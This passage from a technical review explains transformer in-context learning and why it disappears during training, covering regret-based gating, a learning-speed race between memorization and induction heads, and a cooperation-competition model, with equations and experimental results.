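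The same calculation shows why ICL lasts longer for rare classes. The table's error depends on how often a query has occurred, whereas the in-context error doesn't. In the synthetic data that Chan, Chen and colleagues used, five common classes share 90% of the queries and five rare classes share 10%, so each common class is the query in 18% of sequences and each rare class in 2%. If both needed 185 examples, a common class would switch after about 1,030 sequences and a rare one after about 9,250. If 95 rare classes shared the same 10%, each would switch after about 176,000.

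Between these points, the gate uses recall for common classes and the context for rare ones. This would explain why the two strategies coexisted under the Zipfian distributions of the 2022 experiments. It also implies that a network loses ICL one class at a time as it sees more examples of the rare classes.

### How training could approximate the choice

The idealized gate compares test errors, which a network doesn't observe during training. Chan, Chen and colleagues address this with the concept of regret, which comes from the theory of online learning. An online learner predicts one sample at a time and updates its parameters after each. Its regret after $n$ samples is

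$$\text{Regret}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(f_t(\tilde x_t), y_t) - \min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell(f(\tilde x_t), y_t).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss, using its current parameters at each step. The second is the total loss of the best fixed parameters, chosen in hindsight. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $n$, so its average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters. For example, if regret grows as $\sqrt n$, a hundred times as many samples reduce the average regret per sample tenfold.

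The parameters at step $t$ depend only on earlier samples, so if every sample is new and drawn independently, the loss at each step before the update is an unbiased estimate of the current predictor's test error. The loss on a repeated sample doesn't provide this estimate, because the network may already have stored the sample's answer.

In the paper's algorithm, each sample first updates the table and the in-context predictor according to their own losses. The gate then receives the loss

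$$m_t(\alpha) = \alpha(\tilde x_t)\,\big[\ell_t(g_t) - \ell_t(h_t)\big].$$

When the table did better on the sample, the bracket is negative and raising $\alpha$ lowers the loss. The best fixed gate in hindsight picks, for each sequence, the predictor with the smaller total loss. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a blend of two predictions never costs more than the same blend of their losses. Chan, Chen and colleagues use this to show that

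$$\sum_{t}\ell_t(f_t) - \sum_t \ell_t(g^*) \;\le\; \text{Regret}_n(\alpha) + \text{Regret}_n(g),$$

where $g^*$ is the best table. Standard gradient methods keep both terms on the right sublinear in this setting, so the combined predictor eventually does at least as well on average as the best table. A further result in the appendix compares it with the best combination of table, in-context predictor and gate.

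### What the regret argument leaves out

The largest omission, which Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is the extra error the network makes while learning the in-context predictor. The inequality above leaves this error out because it compares the network only with the best table. The appendix version adds the regret of $h$ to the right-hand side but does not bound it. The theory therefore predicts which strategy wins if the network can learn both, but not how long an induction head takes to form.

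*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi et al., 2026) shows that this penalty can be enormous. It studies state space models, recurrent networks that compress the context into a memory of fixed size. (The gating in the title controls how fast this memory fades, not the choice between strategies.) In the paper's task, the context contains the query item with a label that has a small chance of being flipped. The correct answer is the label as shown, so copying is always right, while recall fails only in the few cases where the label was flipped.

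When memory faded quickly, Tong and colleagues' simplified model learned recall first and kept using it for a long time, even though copying had lower test error. If a fraction $a$ of the matching item's signal remains at the query, the time needed to move away from recall is of order $1/(a\log(1/a))$ for small $a$. Reducing $a$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes this time about 50 times as long, and $a$ shrinks exponentially with the distance between the item and the query. The model does eventually switch to copying, so test error still predicts the long-run strategy, but a finite training run can easily end with the worse one.

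The gate raises a separate difficulty because it has its own value for each whole sequence. The bound on its regret grows as $\sqrt{Dn}$, where $D$ is the number of distinct sequences seen so far. Ten items with fixed labels and eight context positions allow a billion sequences. While nearly every sequence is new, $D$ is close to $n$, so the bound grows as fast as $n$ and doesn't guarantee that the average regret shrinks. A useful gate therefore has to generalize across sequences. For continuous inputs, the appendix assumes a gate with finitely many parameters, a convex loss and enough flexibility to separate the two kinds of input.

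Ordinary training also differs from the algorithm in how the gate affects learning. In the algorithm, the table is trained on its own loss on every sample, even when the gate gives the table's prediction no weight. In a network trained end to end on the combined prediction, the gradient reaching the table is multiplied by $\alpha$, so a strategy that the network rarely uses also improves slowly. The algorithm therefore excludes one way the strategies could interfere with each other.

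### Synthetic experiments

To test the model, Chan, Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. Each class had a prototype, a random 64-dimensional vector of length 1. They made each item by adding Gaussian noise to its class's prototype and rescaling the result to length 1. The context held one labelled item, which belonged to the query's class in 90% of sequences.

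They used two reference networks to estimate the error of each strategy. They trained one only on sequences with irrelevant context, so it had to use its weights, and the other only on sequences with relevant context. To see which strategy the main transformer used, they shifted the labels at test time, similar to Reddy's swapped-label test.

Each setting used training sets of $2^6$ to $2^{20}$ sequences, with five runs per size. With noise of 0.2 per coordinate, the transformer used the context when the training set was small but lost this ability at larger sizes, as the in-weight reference network caught up with the in-context one. The transformer switched to in-weight learning first for common classes, so at some sizes it recalled the labels of common classes but copied those of rare ones from the context. A visualization of the attention weights showed the first layer focusing on the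 context label at $2^{10}$ sequences and on the query at $2^{20}$.

With noise of 0.4, ICL persisted at every training set size. The in-weight reference network never matched the in-context one on relevant contexts, so the theory predicts no switch. Increasing the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 made ICL last to larger training sets, but it still eventually disappeared. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts.

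The noise result may not hold when the context contains several items, however. At a noise level of 0.4, the noise vector is on average about 3.2 times as long as the prototype, which makes an item's class hard to recognize. This hinders recall but barely affects copying when the context holds a single relevant item, because the network can copy the only label there without comparing anything. With several context items, noise would also hinder matching.

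Longer contexts made ICL harder to learn. With four context items, ICL grew stronger as the number of relevant items rose from one to four. With only one relevant item, the transformer never learned ICL. Neither did the reference network that always had a relevant context, which learned to recall from its weights instead. These results agree with the prediction that irrelevant labels make ICL worse. They also show that the reference networks don't reliably isolate the two strategies, since the "in-context" one sometimes works from its weights.

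Most of these experiments vary the size of the training set, not the length of training. Every run in the basic setting made 50,000 updates on batches of 32, or 1.6 million draws, so the network trained on each sequence about 1.5 times when the set had $2^{20}$ sequences and 25,000 times when it had $2^6$. The regret argument assumes fresh samples, so it doesn't cover the small training sets where ICL was strongest. The comparison of test errors could still hold there, but it would need a different justification.

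Chan, Chen and colleagues also trained the gated model, using small neural networks for the table and the gate. As intended, the gate moved towards the in-weight predictor when that predictor had the lower error. A recurrent network showed the same general pattern as the transformer, including persistent ICL at high noise, so the account doesn't seem to depend on the transformer architecture, at least when the context holds a single item.

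### Handwritten characters and a language model

The Omniglot version used 20 common classes, 1,603 rare classes, two context items, and $10^4$ to $10^6$ training sequences. ICL appeared only on the rare classes, and it faded as the training set grew, even without added noise.

In individual networks trained in this setting, ICL on the rare classes again appeared early and later faded. A rare class came up only about 200 times in 100,000 updates, while a common class came up that often within the first 200 updates. For the common classes, recall may therefore have become good enough before the network had time to develop ICL.

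One Omniglot result contradicts the theory. At the highest image noise level, 1.0, the in-weight reference network never achieved a lower error than the in-context one, yet the transformer still lost ICL as the training set grew. Chan, Chen and colleagues call this their most surprising case and don't explain it. The reference networks may be poor stand-ins for the strategies inside the transformer, but if so, the agreement in the other settings is also weaker evidence for the theory.

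The final experiment fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. Half used real names and cities, and half used invented ones. Afterwards the model correctly answered all four questions with real names and two of the four with invented names. A second test put a contradictory statement before each question, saying that the person lived in an invented city called Kjheergg.

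The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, and the fine-tuned model did so four times. In two of the other cases, the fine-tuned model gave the memorized city (Kingston for Kaitlyn and an invented city for an invented name), and in the remaining two it gave a garbled name that matched neither city. The probability of the memorized city rose in all eight cases, though it often stayed negligible. When the contradictory statement named Toronto instead of "Kjheergg", the fine-tuned model almost always followed the context.

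This shows that fine-tuning can weaken the use of context in a real language model, but it is weak evidence for a gate that compares errors. The garbled answers suggest that fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar word. Chan, Chen and colleagues didn't include a model fine-tuned on unrelated facts, which could have distinguished this general damage from competition with the memorized answers. Also, none of the fine-tuning questions had a useful context, so retaining ICL would not have reduced the model's error on them.

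### When both strategies reach the same loss

The theory makes a clear prediction only when one strategy ends up with a lower loss. Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict which strategy persists when both can solve the task perfectly, as in the original transience experiment by Singh and colleagues.

In the model, if every context label is relevant, the in-context loss floor is only $\epsilon(C-1)$, which comes entirely from the constant that keeps the loss finite. Without that constant, copying has no loss while the table has some at every finite $n_x$, so ICL should last forever. But if imperfect attention leaves any loss $\delta$, the finished table has the lower loss after about $(C-1)/(2\delta)$ examples, which is 4.5 million examples of a single query for ten classes and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. An error far too small to affect accuracy can therefore determine which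 strategy the network ends up using, though perhaps only long after a typical training run has ended.

Chan, Chen and colleagues examined this case by training networks on ten million sequences that always included a relevant context and had no input noise. On the synthetic data, with one context item, ICL showed no sign of disappearing after millions of updates. On Omniglot, with one relevant context item out of two, it weakened after a few million updates but didn't vanish.

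They suggest that the difference comes from how hard each strategy is. Copying the only label in the context requires no matching, while the Omniglot network has to choose between two items and may do so imperfectly. The exact-copy experiment from 2025 supports this explanation, because ICL persisted when matching became easier. But they couldn't test it directly, because measuring the lowest loss that ICL can reach requires a network that relies on ICL alone, and their in-context reference networks sometimes switched to recall. Without an independent measurement of this loss, the theory can fit either outcome by assuming a suitable value for it.

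They also suggest that the gate might favour recall even when the two strategies have the same error. If the gate has to vary smoothly across inputs, sequences without a relevant context, which only recall can solve, would push it towards recall on similar sequences where copying works equally well. This might apply to language models, since the beginning of a document has little useful context. This effect can't explain the loss of ICL in Singh and colleagues' data, where every context was relevant. A table that takes only the query as input also can't represent the mixture of recall and copying that replaced ICL in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues.

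*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* offers a way to handle near-ties by also considering how hard each strategy is to learn. It measures this difficulty as the total loss a network accumulates over 50,000 steps on data that strongly favour one strategy. In both of its tasks, the strategy with the lower total loss came first. This was ICL on Omniglot and IWL on sine-wave regression.

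One experiment supports the idea that the difficulty of learning a strategy affects when networks adopt it. Reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100 made recall easier to learn, and networks then used recall first and the context later. Difficulty explains which strategy appears first better than it explains which one lasts. When the context labels were always correct and the characters' labels never changed, both strategies could solve the task, and the networks still strongly preferred ICL at the end of training. But those runs stopped at 50,000 steps, whereas ICL in Singh and colleagues' original experiment didn't peak until after 500,000.

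## A race between two learning speeds

A network can only pick the more accurate strategy once it has learned both, and the error comparison of Chan, Chen and colleagues leaves out how long that takes. Nguyen and Reddy use these learning times to explain the task-diversity threshold K*, which lies near 10,000 item-label pairs in their classification networks. Above the threshold, the network uses the context because memorizing so many labels takes longer than learning to copy. Nguyen and Reddy found that their network had spare capacity on both sides of the threshold, so a lack of room for more labels doesn't explain the switch.

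### Two outputs that add

Each of Nguyen and Reddy's sequences contains N = 100 items labelled +1 or −1, followed by a query that repeats one of them without its label. Each item and its label are in the same token, so a single attention layer can find the earlier copy of the query and read its label. The network has one attention layer, followed by a three-layer MLP with hidden layers of 512 units.

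The attention layer's output passes through the MLP, which makes even this small network hard to analyse. Nguyen and Reddy therefore wrote down a simpler model that imitates it. They stress that they did not derive this model from the transformer, so its support has to come from experiments. For a query $x_q$ the model computes

$$z = \phi(x_q) + w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j^\top x_q}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_k^\top x_q}},$$

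and gives the label +1 the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term, $\phi$, is the output of an MLP that receives only the query, so all it can do is memorize. The second comes from an attention head, which averages the context labels $\ell_j$ with weights $a_j$. The parameter $\beta$ is the sharpness of the match: the larger it is, the more the head favours items that resemble the query. The parameter $w$ is the strength with which the averaged label affects the output.

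The model assumes that the MLP and the head work independently, with the MLP doing all the memorizing, the head doing all the matching, and their outputs added together. It also assumes that $\beta$ and $w$ capture everything important about how the head learns, although the real head has more than 12,000 weights. Independence is the riskier assumption, since Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that the two strategies can cooperate as well as compete. Still, when Nguyen and Reddy trained the simplified model, it reproduced the sharp threshold, the sudden onset of ICL and, with a penalty on the head, ICL's later disappearance.

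### The loss early in training

To get a formula for the loss, Nguyen and Reddy assume that K is much larger than N and that the items have very many dimensions. With K = 10,000 and N = 100, there is only about a 1% chance that the context contains a second copy of the query. With enough dimensions, $x_j^\top x_q$ is 1 for the copy and 0 for every other item, so the copy receives a share $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$ of the attention. For N = 100, this share is 1% at $\beta = 0$ and reaches one half when $\beta$ is about 4.6.

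Real items with 63 components are less cleanly separated. Among 99 random vectors, the one most similar to the query typically has a dot product of about 0.3 with it. The theory must therefore fail for very long contexts, and Nguyen and Reddy leave open how long the context can be at a given dimension before it does.

While $w$ and $\beta$ are still small, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \big\langle \log(1+e^{-\phi})\big\rangle - \frac{c_1}{N}\Big(e^{\beta} w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\Big).$$

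Here $\phi$ counts as positive when the MLP favours the right label, and the angle brackets average over the K items. The first term is the loss of the MLP on its own. The second is the amount by which the head reduces it. Two quantities in it depend on how much the MLP has memorized:

$$c_1 = \langle\sigma(-\phi)\rangle, \qquad c_2 = 1 - \langle \sigma(-\phi)^2\rangle / c_1.$$

The more important one is $c_1$, the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as memorization proceeds, while $c_2$ rises from 1/2 towards 1.

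Part of the benefit in the product $e^\beta w$ does not depend on matching. Even when the head attends to all items equally, the right label is one of the N labels it averages, which shifts the average towards the right answer by 1/N. Sharper attention on the copy increases this shift. The $w^2$ term is the error from random variation in the other labels, which the head also passes on to the output.

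Gradient descent on this loss gives the two growth equations:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}.$$

### A long wait, then a jump

Both rates contain the factor 1/N, so with 100 pairs in the context they start very small. At first only $w$ grows, because averaging the labels lowers the loss slightly even when attention doesn't depend on similarity. Once $w$ is positive, sharper attention also lowers the loss, so $\beta$ grows too. A larger $\beta$ increases both rates through the factor $e^\beta$, so growth accelerates until the head attends almost entirely to the copy.

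To find out how long this takes, start from $w = 0$ and $\beta = \beta_0$, and drop the term $c_2 w$, which is small at first. Dividing one equation by the other leaves $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, so $w = \sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$. Putting this into the equation for $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\; e^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the MLP has memorized nothing, so that $c_1$ stays at 1/2. Integrating from $\beta_0$ to infinity then gives the time at which ICL appears:

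$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\, N e^{-\beta_0}.$$

The unit of time is a fixed but unknown number of training steps, so the formula predicts the ratios of waiting times (doubling N doubles the wait) but not how many steps each wait lasts.

The same integral shows why the change looks abrupt. In this approximation, the first increase of 1 in $\beta$ takes 84% of the waiting time. If $\beta$ starts at 0, this increase raises the attention on the copy only from 1% to 2.7%, which hardly affects accuracy. The rest of the rise, including the point where the copy gets half the attention, takes the remaining 16%.

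The waiting time depends exponentially on the starting value $\beta_0$, which is set by the random initial weights. A network that starts at −0.5 has a waiting time about 2.7 times as long as one that starts at +0.5. If the starting values follow a bell curve, the waiting times have a long right tail, so a few runs take much longer than the rest. When $\beta_0$ is strongly negative, the dependence is even steeper, and the waiting time is about $N e^{-2\beta_0}$.

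### How memorization slows the head

With a finite pool, the MLP memorizes labels while the head is still in its slow phase. This lowers $c_1$, a factor in the growth equations for both $w$ and $\beta$, so both grow more slowly. The MLP slows the head only by removing errors that would otherwise have trained it, not by taking away weights or attention.

Before ICL appears, by contrast, the head has almost no effect on the MLP. The head's part of the loss is only of order 1/N, so the MLP memorizes about as fast as it would without the head.

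One quantity describes the effect of memorization on the waiting time:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

It works like a clock that runs at normal speed while the MLP knows nothing and slows down as the MLP memorizes. ICL appears when the clock reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$. If the MLP finishes memorizing first, the clock stops at a final value $I_K(\infty)$ below $t_{\text{ICL}}$, and ICL never appears. The condition for ICL is therefore

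$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty).$$

Nguyen and Reddy interpret $I_K(\infty)$ as the time the MLP needs to memorize K pairs.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of a wrong label decays exponentially. If the memorization time is twice $t_{\text{ICL}}$, ICL appears after 1.4 times $t_{\text{ICL}}$. If it is only 10% longer than $t_{\text{ICL}}$, ICL appears after 2.6 times $t_{\text{ICL}}$, and if it is 1% longer, after 4.7 times. If it is shorter than $t_{\text{ICL}}$, ICL never appears. ICL therefore appears very late only when the two times are nearly equal, and most runs close to the threshold should either acquire ICL fairly soon or not at all.

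### Memorization time and the threshold

The growth equations don't predict the memorization time, and Nguyen and Reddy know of no theory that does for a typical MLP. They measured it by training MLPs without an attention head on pools of different sizes. The result was a power law,

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7.$$

Ten times as many pairs take only about five times as long. Each pair in the larger pool is the query a tenth as often, so by this measure the MLP needs about half as many encounters with each pair. The exponent may well be specific to this kind of network and data. In diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the time until memorization begins grows in proportion to training set size.

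At the threshold the two times are equal, so $N e^{-\beta_0} \propto (K^*)^{\nu}$, or

$$K^* \propto N^{1/\nu}\, e^{-\beta_0/\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.7$, K* grows roughly as $N^{1.43}$. Doubling the context length N doubles the ICL time, and the pool must be about 2.7 times as large for the MLP to take twice as long to learn it. If K* is 10,000 at N = 100, it should be about 27,000 at N = 200 and 3,700 at N = 50.

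This makes long contexts an obstacle to ICL in this task. A context of any length contains only one useful copy of the query, so the extra pairs are distractors.

The formula also explains why the threshold is not sharp. Lowering $\beta_0$ by 0.5 doubles K*, so over a range of pool sizes, the random initial weights determine whether a network memorizes or copies.

### Limited storage or limited speed

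The behaviour of $I_K(t)$ after long training distinguishes the two explanations of the threshold. If it grows without limit, the MLP never removes enough of the loss to stop the head from learning, and ICL eventually appears. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. Its threshold is the smallest K for which $I_K(t)$ grows without limit. If $I_K(t)$ levels off, the MLP could store the whole pool, and the threshold depends on whether the MLP or the head learns faster.

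For their MLP, $I_K(t)$ levelled off for every pool size they tried between 500 and 50,000 pairs. This range extends well above the threshold of about 10,000, so speed rather than storage was the limit here. They caution that storage may be the limit in other settings, and Gibson and colleagues later found signs of a separate storage threshold in a Markov-chain task.

The criterion requires slightly more than complete memorization. If the probability of a wrong label fell as 1/t, it would go to zero, but $I_K(t)$ would still grow logarithmically. No finite experiment can exclude such slow decay, though its effect over any practical length of training would be small.

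Skewed data can also keep $I_K(t)$ growing. When pair frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of at most 1, most of the loss comes from rare pairs that the network doesn't memorize, so the head always has errors to learn from. This would help explain why ICL persisted alongside IWL in Chan and colleagues' 2022 Omniglot experiments when the skew was moderate.

### Why in-context learning fades again

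Once ICL has appeared, the head puts nearly all its attention on the copy, and the loss takes a simpler form. Nguyen and Reddy add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}, \qquad c_3 = \langle e^{-\phi}\rangle.$$

The factor $c_3$ measures the loss that memorization has yet to remove. It starts near 1 and falls as the MLP improves.

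Without a penalty, $w$ goes on growing at an ever slower rate, and the network keeps ICL. With a penalty, $w$ settles where the gain from a stronger output equals the cost of a larger weight, which is where $c_3 e^{-w} = \lambda w$. The solution is

$$w = W(c_3/\lambda),$$

where the Lambert function $W(x)$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by its own exponential.

With a penalty of 0.001, $w$ is about 4.7 when $c_3$ is 0.5. If the MLP's output is neutral for a new item, the copied label then gets a probability of 0.99. When $c_3$ has fallen to 0.05, $w$ is 2.9 and the probability is 0.95. When $c_3$ reaches 0.001, $w$ is 0.57 and the probability is only 0.64.

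However, once the MLP has memorized the pool, it also makes confident predictions for new items, and these are right only half the time. They can easily outweigh a weak head's output, so accuracy on the ICL test falls to chance.

The decline is slow because the head has removed most of the errors that would train the MLP. When $w$ is 4.7, the factor $e^{-w}$ reduces the pressure to memorize about a hundredfold. The MLP still memorizes, though, and as it does, a large $w$ becomes less useful and the penalty shrinks it.

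The training loss falls throughout. In the example, the prediction loss $c_3 e^{-w}$ equals $\lambda w$, so it drops from 0.0047 to 0.0006 while the network loses ICL. The model thus reproduces the puzzling loss of ICL during training even as the training loss improves.

Nguyen and Reddy also varied the penalty on the full transformer's attention layer. A stronger penalty made ICL fade sooner, and a very strong one kept it from appearing at all. When the penalty was very weak, ICL did not fade before the run ended.

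### Six tests on the full transformer

The derivations describe the simplified model, so Nguyen and Reddy tested six of its predictions on the original one-layer transformer.

The most demanding prediction is how the threshold K* depends on context length N. For each of several values of N, they trained networks on pools of different sizes and located K* by fitting an S-shaped curve to the ICL accuracies. The threshold grew as $N^{1.41}$, compared with a predicted exponent of 1.43. The prediction uses the memorization exponent from separate MLPs, so it was not fitted to the transformer's thresholds.

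The agreement to within 0.02 is partly luck, because the memorization exponent is only known to be about 0.7. If it were 0.65, the prediction would be 1.54, and if it were 0.75, the prediction would be 1.33. The result is still strong evidence against a storage limit. The number of labels an MLP can hold doesn't depend on the number of pairs in the context, so a threshold due to storage should not change with N.

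The ICL time should grow in proportion to N. Nguyen and Reddy measured it without interference from memorization by drawing a new pool at every training step and recording when ICL accuracy passed 95%. Across roughly a hundred seeds for each context length, the median time rose linearly with N. It also rose linearly in a two-layer transformer.

The same runs showed the predicted long tail at every context length. In the model, this spread comes from the starting value of $\beta$, but other causes could also produce a long tail.

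Of the roughly 250 networks trained at K = 9,666, some acquired ICL early and the rest never did during the run. This is the pattern to expect if memorization ends a network's chance to acquire ICL, though some of the rest could in principle have acquired it later.

The next prediction relates the losses on the ICL and IWL tests between the appearance of ICL and its disappearance. On the ICL test the head finds the copy, and the loss is about $e^{-w}$. On the IWL test there is no copy, so a head with sharp attention picks the most similar item, whose label is wrong half the time. A confident wrong answer costs about $w$, which makes the average loss about $w/2$. Together these give

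$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}}.$$

At $w = 4.7$ the ICL loss is about 0.009 and the IWL loss is about 2.3. Guessing would give an IWL loss of 0.69, so a strong tendency to copy makes the network do worse than guessing when there is nothing to copy. After ICL has faded, the same relation holds with the two losses exchanged, because the MLP now makes confident predictions where it has no information.

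Nguyen and Reddy found a close match in the runs that showed transience. This match gives limited support to the independence assumption, because each half of the derivation neglects the output of either the head or the MLP. It shows that the head dominates early and the MLP late, but doesn't test whether their outputs simply add in between.

The last test removes the small advantage that sets the head on the right course. If every context contains exactly N/2 labels of each kind, their plain average is always zero and contains no hint of the answer. The head's contribution to the early loss becomes

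$$-\frac{c_1}{N}\, w\,(e^{\beta}-1),$$

which is negative, and so helpful, when $w$ and $\beta$ are both positive or both negative. From a small starting point, the sign of $w_0 + \beta_0$ decides which way they go. Two positive values lead to ICL. Two negative values give a head that avoids the copy and reverses the average of the other labels. In a balanced context this points to the right answer, because the other labels contain one fewer of the correct kind, but the signal is very weak.

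As predicted, far fewer networks acquired ICL when trained on balanced contexts than on ordinary ones, and the threshold moved to much larger pools. Nguyen and Reddy ran about 20 seeds for each K at N = 100 and counted a network as having acquired ICL if its final ICL accuracy exceeded 75%. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never acquired ICL and some settled on intermediate solutions. Of the six results, this is the hardest to explain without the model, because a perfectly balanced context would seem no harder to copy from than a random one.

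### How far the linear law extends

ICL time is probably proportional to N only when each token holds both an item and its label. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified two-layer network in which items and labels occupy separate tokens. It proves that the time until an induction head forms grows as $N^2$, and its simulations agree.

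The additional factor of N comes from the extra step. The network first learns to output whatever its second layer retrieves, which takes a time proportional to N. The second layer must then learn to find the right label using the item paired with it. An untrained first layer spreads its attention over the context, so the signal it passes from that item to the label has a strength of only order 1/N. The output also depends on the right label with a weight of only 1/N, so the second layer learns at a rate of order $1/N^2$. The first layer learns quickly after that.

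The proof assumes weights that start at zero, exactly orthogonal inputs, and only three learnable parameters, so it is no closer to a real transformer than Nguyen and Reddy's model. But under this law, the threshold would be much more sensitive to context length. If memorization time still grew as $K^{0.7}$, K* would grow as $N^{2.9}$, and doubling the context would multiply K* by about seven. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues derive a learning time that grows as N/log N under one form of training. The idea of comparing two learning times still applies despite these differences, but the exponent 1.43 is specific to one task format.

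### The conflict over weight decay

Nguyen and Reddy's networks lose ICL only if weight decay is heavier on the attention head than on the MLP, whereas moderate weight decay on the whole network preserved ICL in the original transience experiment. Weight decay seems to have opposite effects in the two results.

Nguyen and Reddy reply that a single penalty on a large network affects several circuits, and that these effects are hard to separate. For example, the head's output may pass through the MLP, so a penalty on the MLP could slow both memorizing and copying. They suggest that this may explain the puzzling observations.

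The reply convincingly explains why weight decay can preserve ICL. Suppose the penalty also limits the MLP, so that $c_3$ can't fall below 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $w$ then stays at 2.9 or higher and the network keeps ICL. The outcome depends on whether the penalty hinders the MLP or the attention layers more. This fits the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which penalizing only the MLPs prolonged ICL and penalizing only the attention layers did not.

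The reply doesn't explain why ICL faded without a penalty. In the model, the rate of change of $w$ after onset is $c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda w$. With $\lambda = 0$ this is always positive, so $w$ can't decline. Nguyen and Reddy say that transience in their model requires some penalty, however small. Singh and colleagues used none in their default runs, and ICL disappeared anyway. The model therefore describes one way a network can lose ICL, but not how ICL disappeared in the experiment where the phenomenon was discovered.

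The difference may come from imperfect matching, which the theory excludes by assuming an exact copy of the query and orthogonal distractors. With Omniglot drawings, the head's occasional mismatches produce a high loss when $w$ is large, so $w$ should stop growing at some finite value even without a penalty. The MLP's output on memorized items has no such limit, so it could keep growing until it outweighs the head's. The race would then explain which strategy appears first, but not which one lasts.

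## When the two strategies share parts

The model of a race between learning speeds assumes that copying and recalling use separate parts of the network, so each strategy affects the other only by removing errors the other could have learned from. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that this assumption is false for a two-layer transformer that acquires and then loses ICL. The two strategies compete for the first layer but use the same second layer, so training one also trains part of the other. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and describe it with a small mathematical model. In that model, ICL can disappear without weight decay, which the race model can't explain.

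### The hybrid that replaces in-context learning

The transformer had eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. It was trained on 12,800 character classes. Each context contained two labelled drawings, one of which was from the same class as the query.

After ICL had faded, the network still depended on the context. When the right label appeared beside the wrong drawing, the network chose correctly between the two context labels 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the context, its accuracy over all 12,800 labels was about 0.08%. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It uses stored associations between characters and labels, but works only when the context contains the right label.

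In both strategies, second-layer heads attend from the query to one of the context labels and copy that label to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer writes at the label's position. For ICL, the label attends to the drawing before it, so the second layer can attend to the label whose drawing resembles the query. For CIWL, the label attends to itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not verify directly, that the first layer then supplies a stored prototype of the label's character, which the second layer compares with the query.

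Researchers tested whether the second layer stays the same during training by taking saved copies of the network from throughout training and replacing each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. From the time ICL began to form, this replacement hardly changed the network's behaviour. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore takes place in the first layer.

### Four vectors and one loss

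The model extends an earlier one for a single strategy. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) represented an induction head by three vectors, one for each part that training has to get right. The product of the three determines how well the head works.

Learning starts slowly because of this product. Suppose each vector has reached a tenth of its target. The product is then a thousandth of its target, and the squared error has fallen by 0.2%. If two of the vectors were already correct and the third had reached a tenth of its target, the error would have fallen by 19%. The missing part is therefore much easier to learn when the other parts are already in place.

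The 2025 model has four vectors. Vector $a$ is the first-layer part of ICL, $d$ is the first-layer part of CIWL, and $b$ and $c$ are the second-layer parts that both strategies use. Stars mark the target values. Each strategy has its own error:

$$L_{\text{ICL}} = \lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{CIWL}} = \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2.$$

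The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the table of all products that take one element from each vector, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. In the simulations, Singh and colleagues also scale each sum by the size of its table. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1)\,L_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task. The constant $\mu_1$ is the error that remains even when the network has learned ICL perfectly, so a positive $\mu_1$ gives CIWL the advantage in the long run. The last term penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, because a first-layer head that attends fully to the previous token can't also attend to its own position.

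Gradient descent changes the vectors in proportion to

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot a &\propto -L_{\text{CIWL}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{ICL}}}{\partial a} - 2\alpha\lVert d\rVert^2 a,\\
\dot d &\propto -(L_{\text{ICL}}+\mu_1)\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CIWL}}}{\partial d} - 2\alpha\lVert a\rVert^2 d,\\
\dot b &\propto -L_{\text{CIWL}}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{ICL}}}{\partial b} - (L_{\text{ICL}}+\mu_1)\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CIWL}}}{\partial b}.
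\end{aligned}$$

The equation for $c$ has the same form as the one for $b$. The two strategies cooperate through these shared vectors because both pull them towards the same targets. They compete because each strategy's learning signal shrinks as the other's error falls, as in the race model, and because the $\alpha$ terms push $a$ and $d$ towards zero whenever both are present.

### One run in numbers

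Singh and colleagues gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ 20 elements each and $d$ 160 elements, with $\mu_1 = \alpha = 0.1$. The longer vector makes CIWL slower to learn because, with the scaled errors, each element of $d$ is pulled roughly an eighth as strongly as an element of $a$ under equal conditions.

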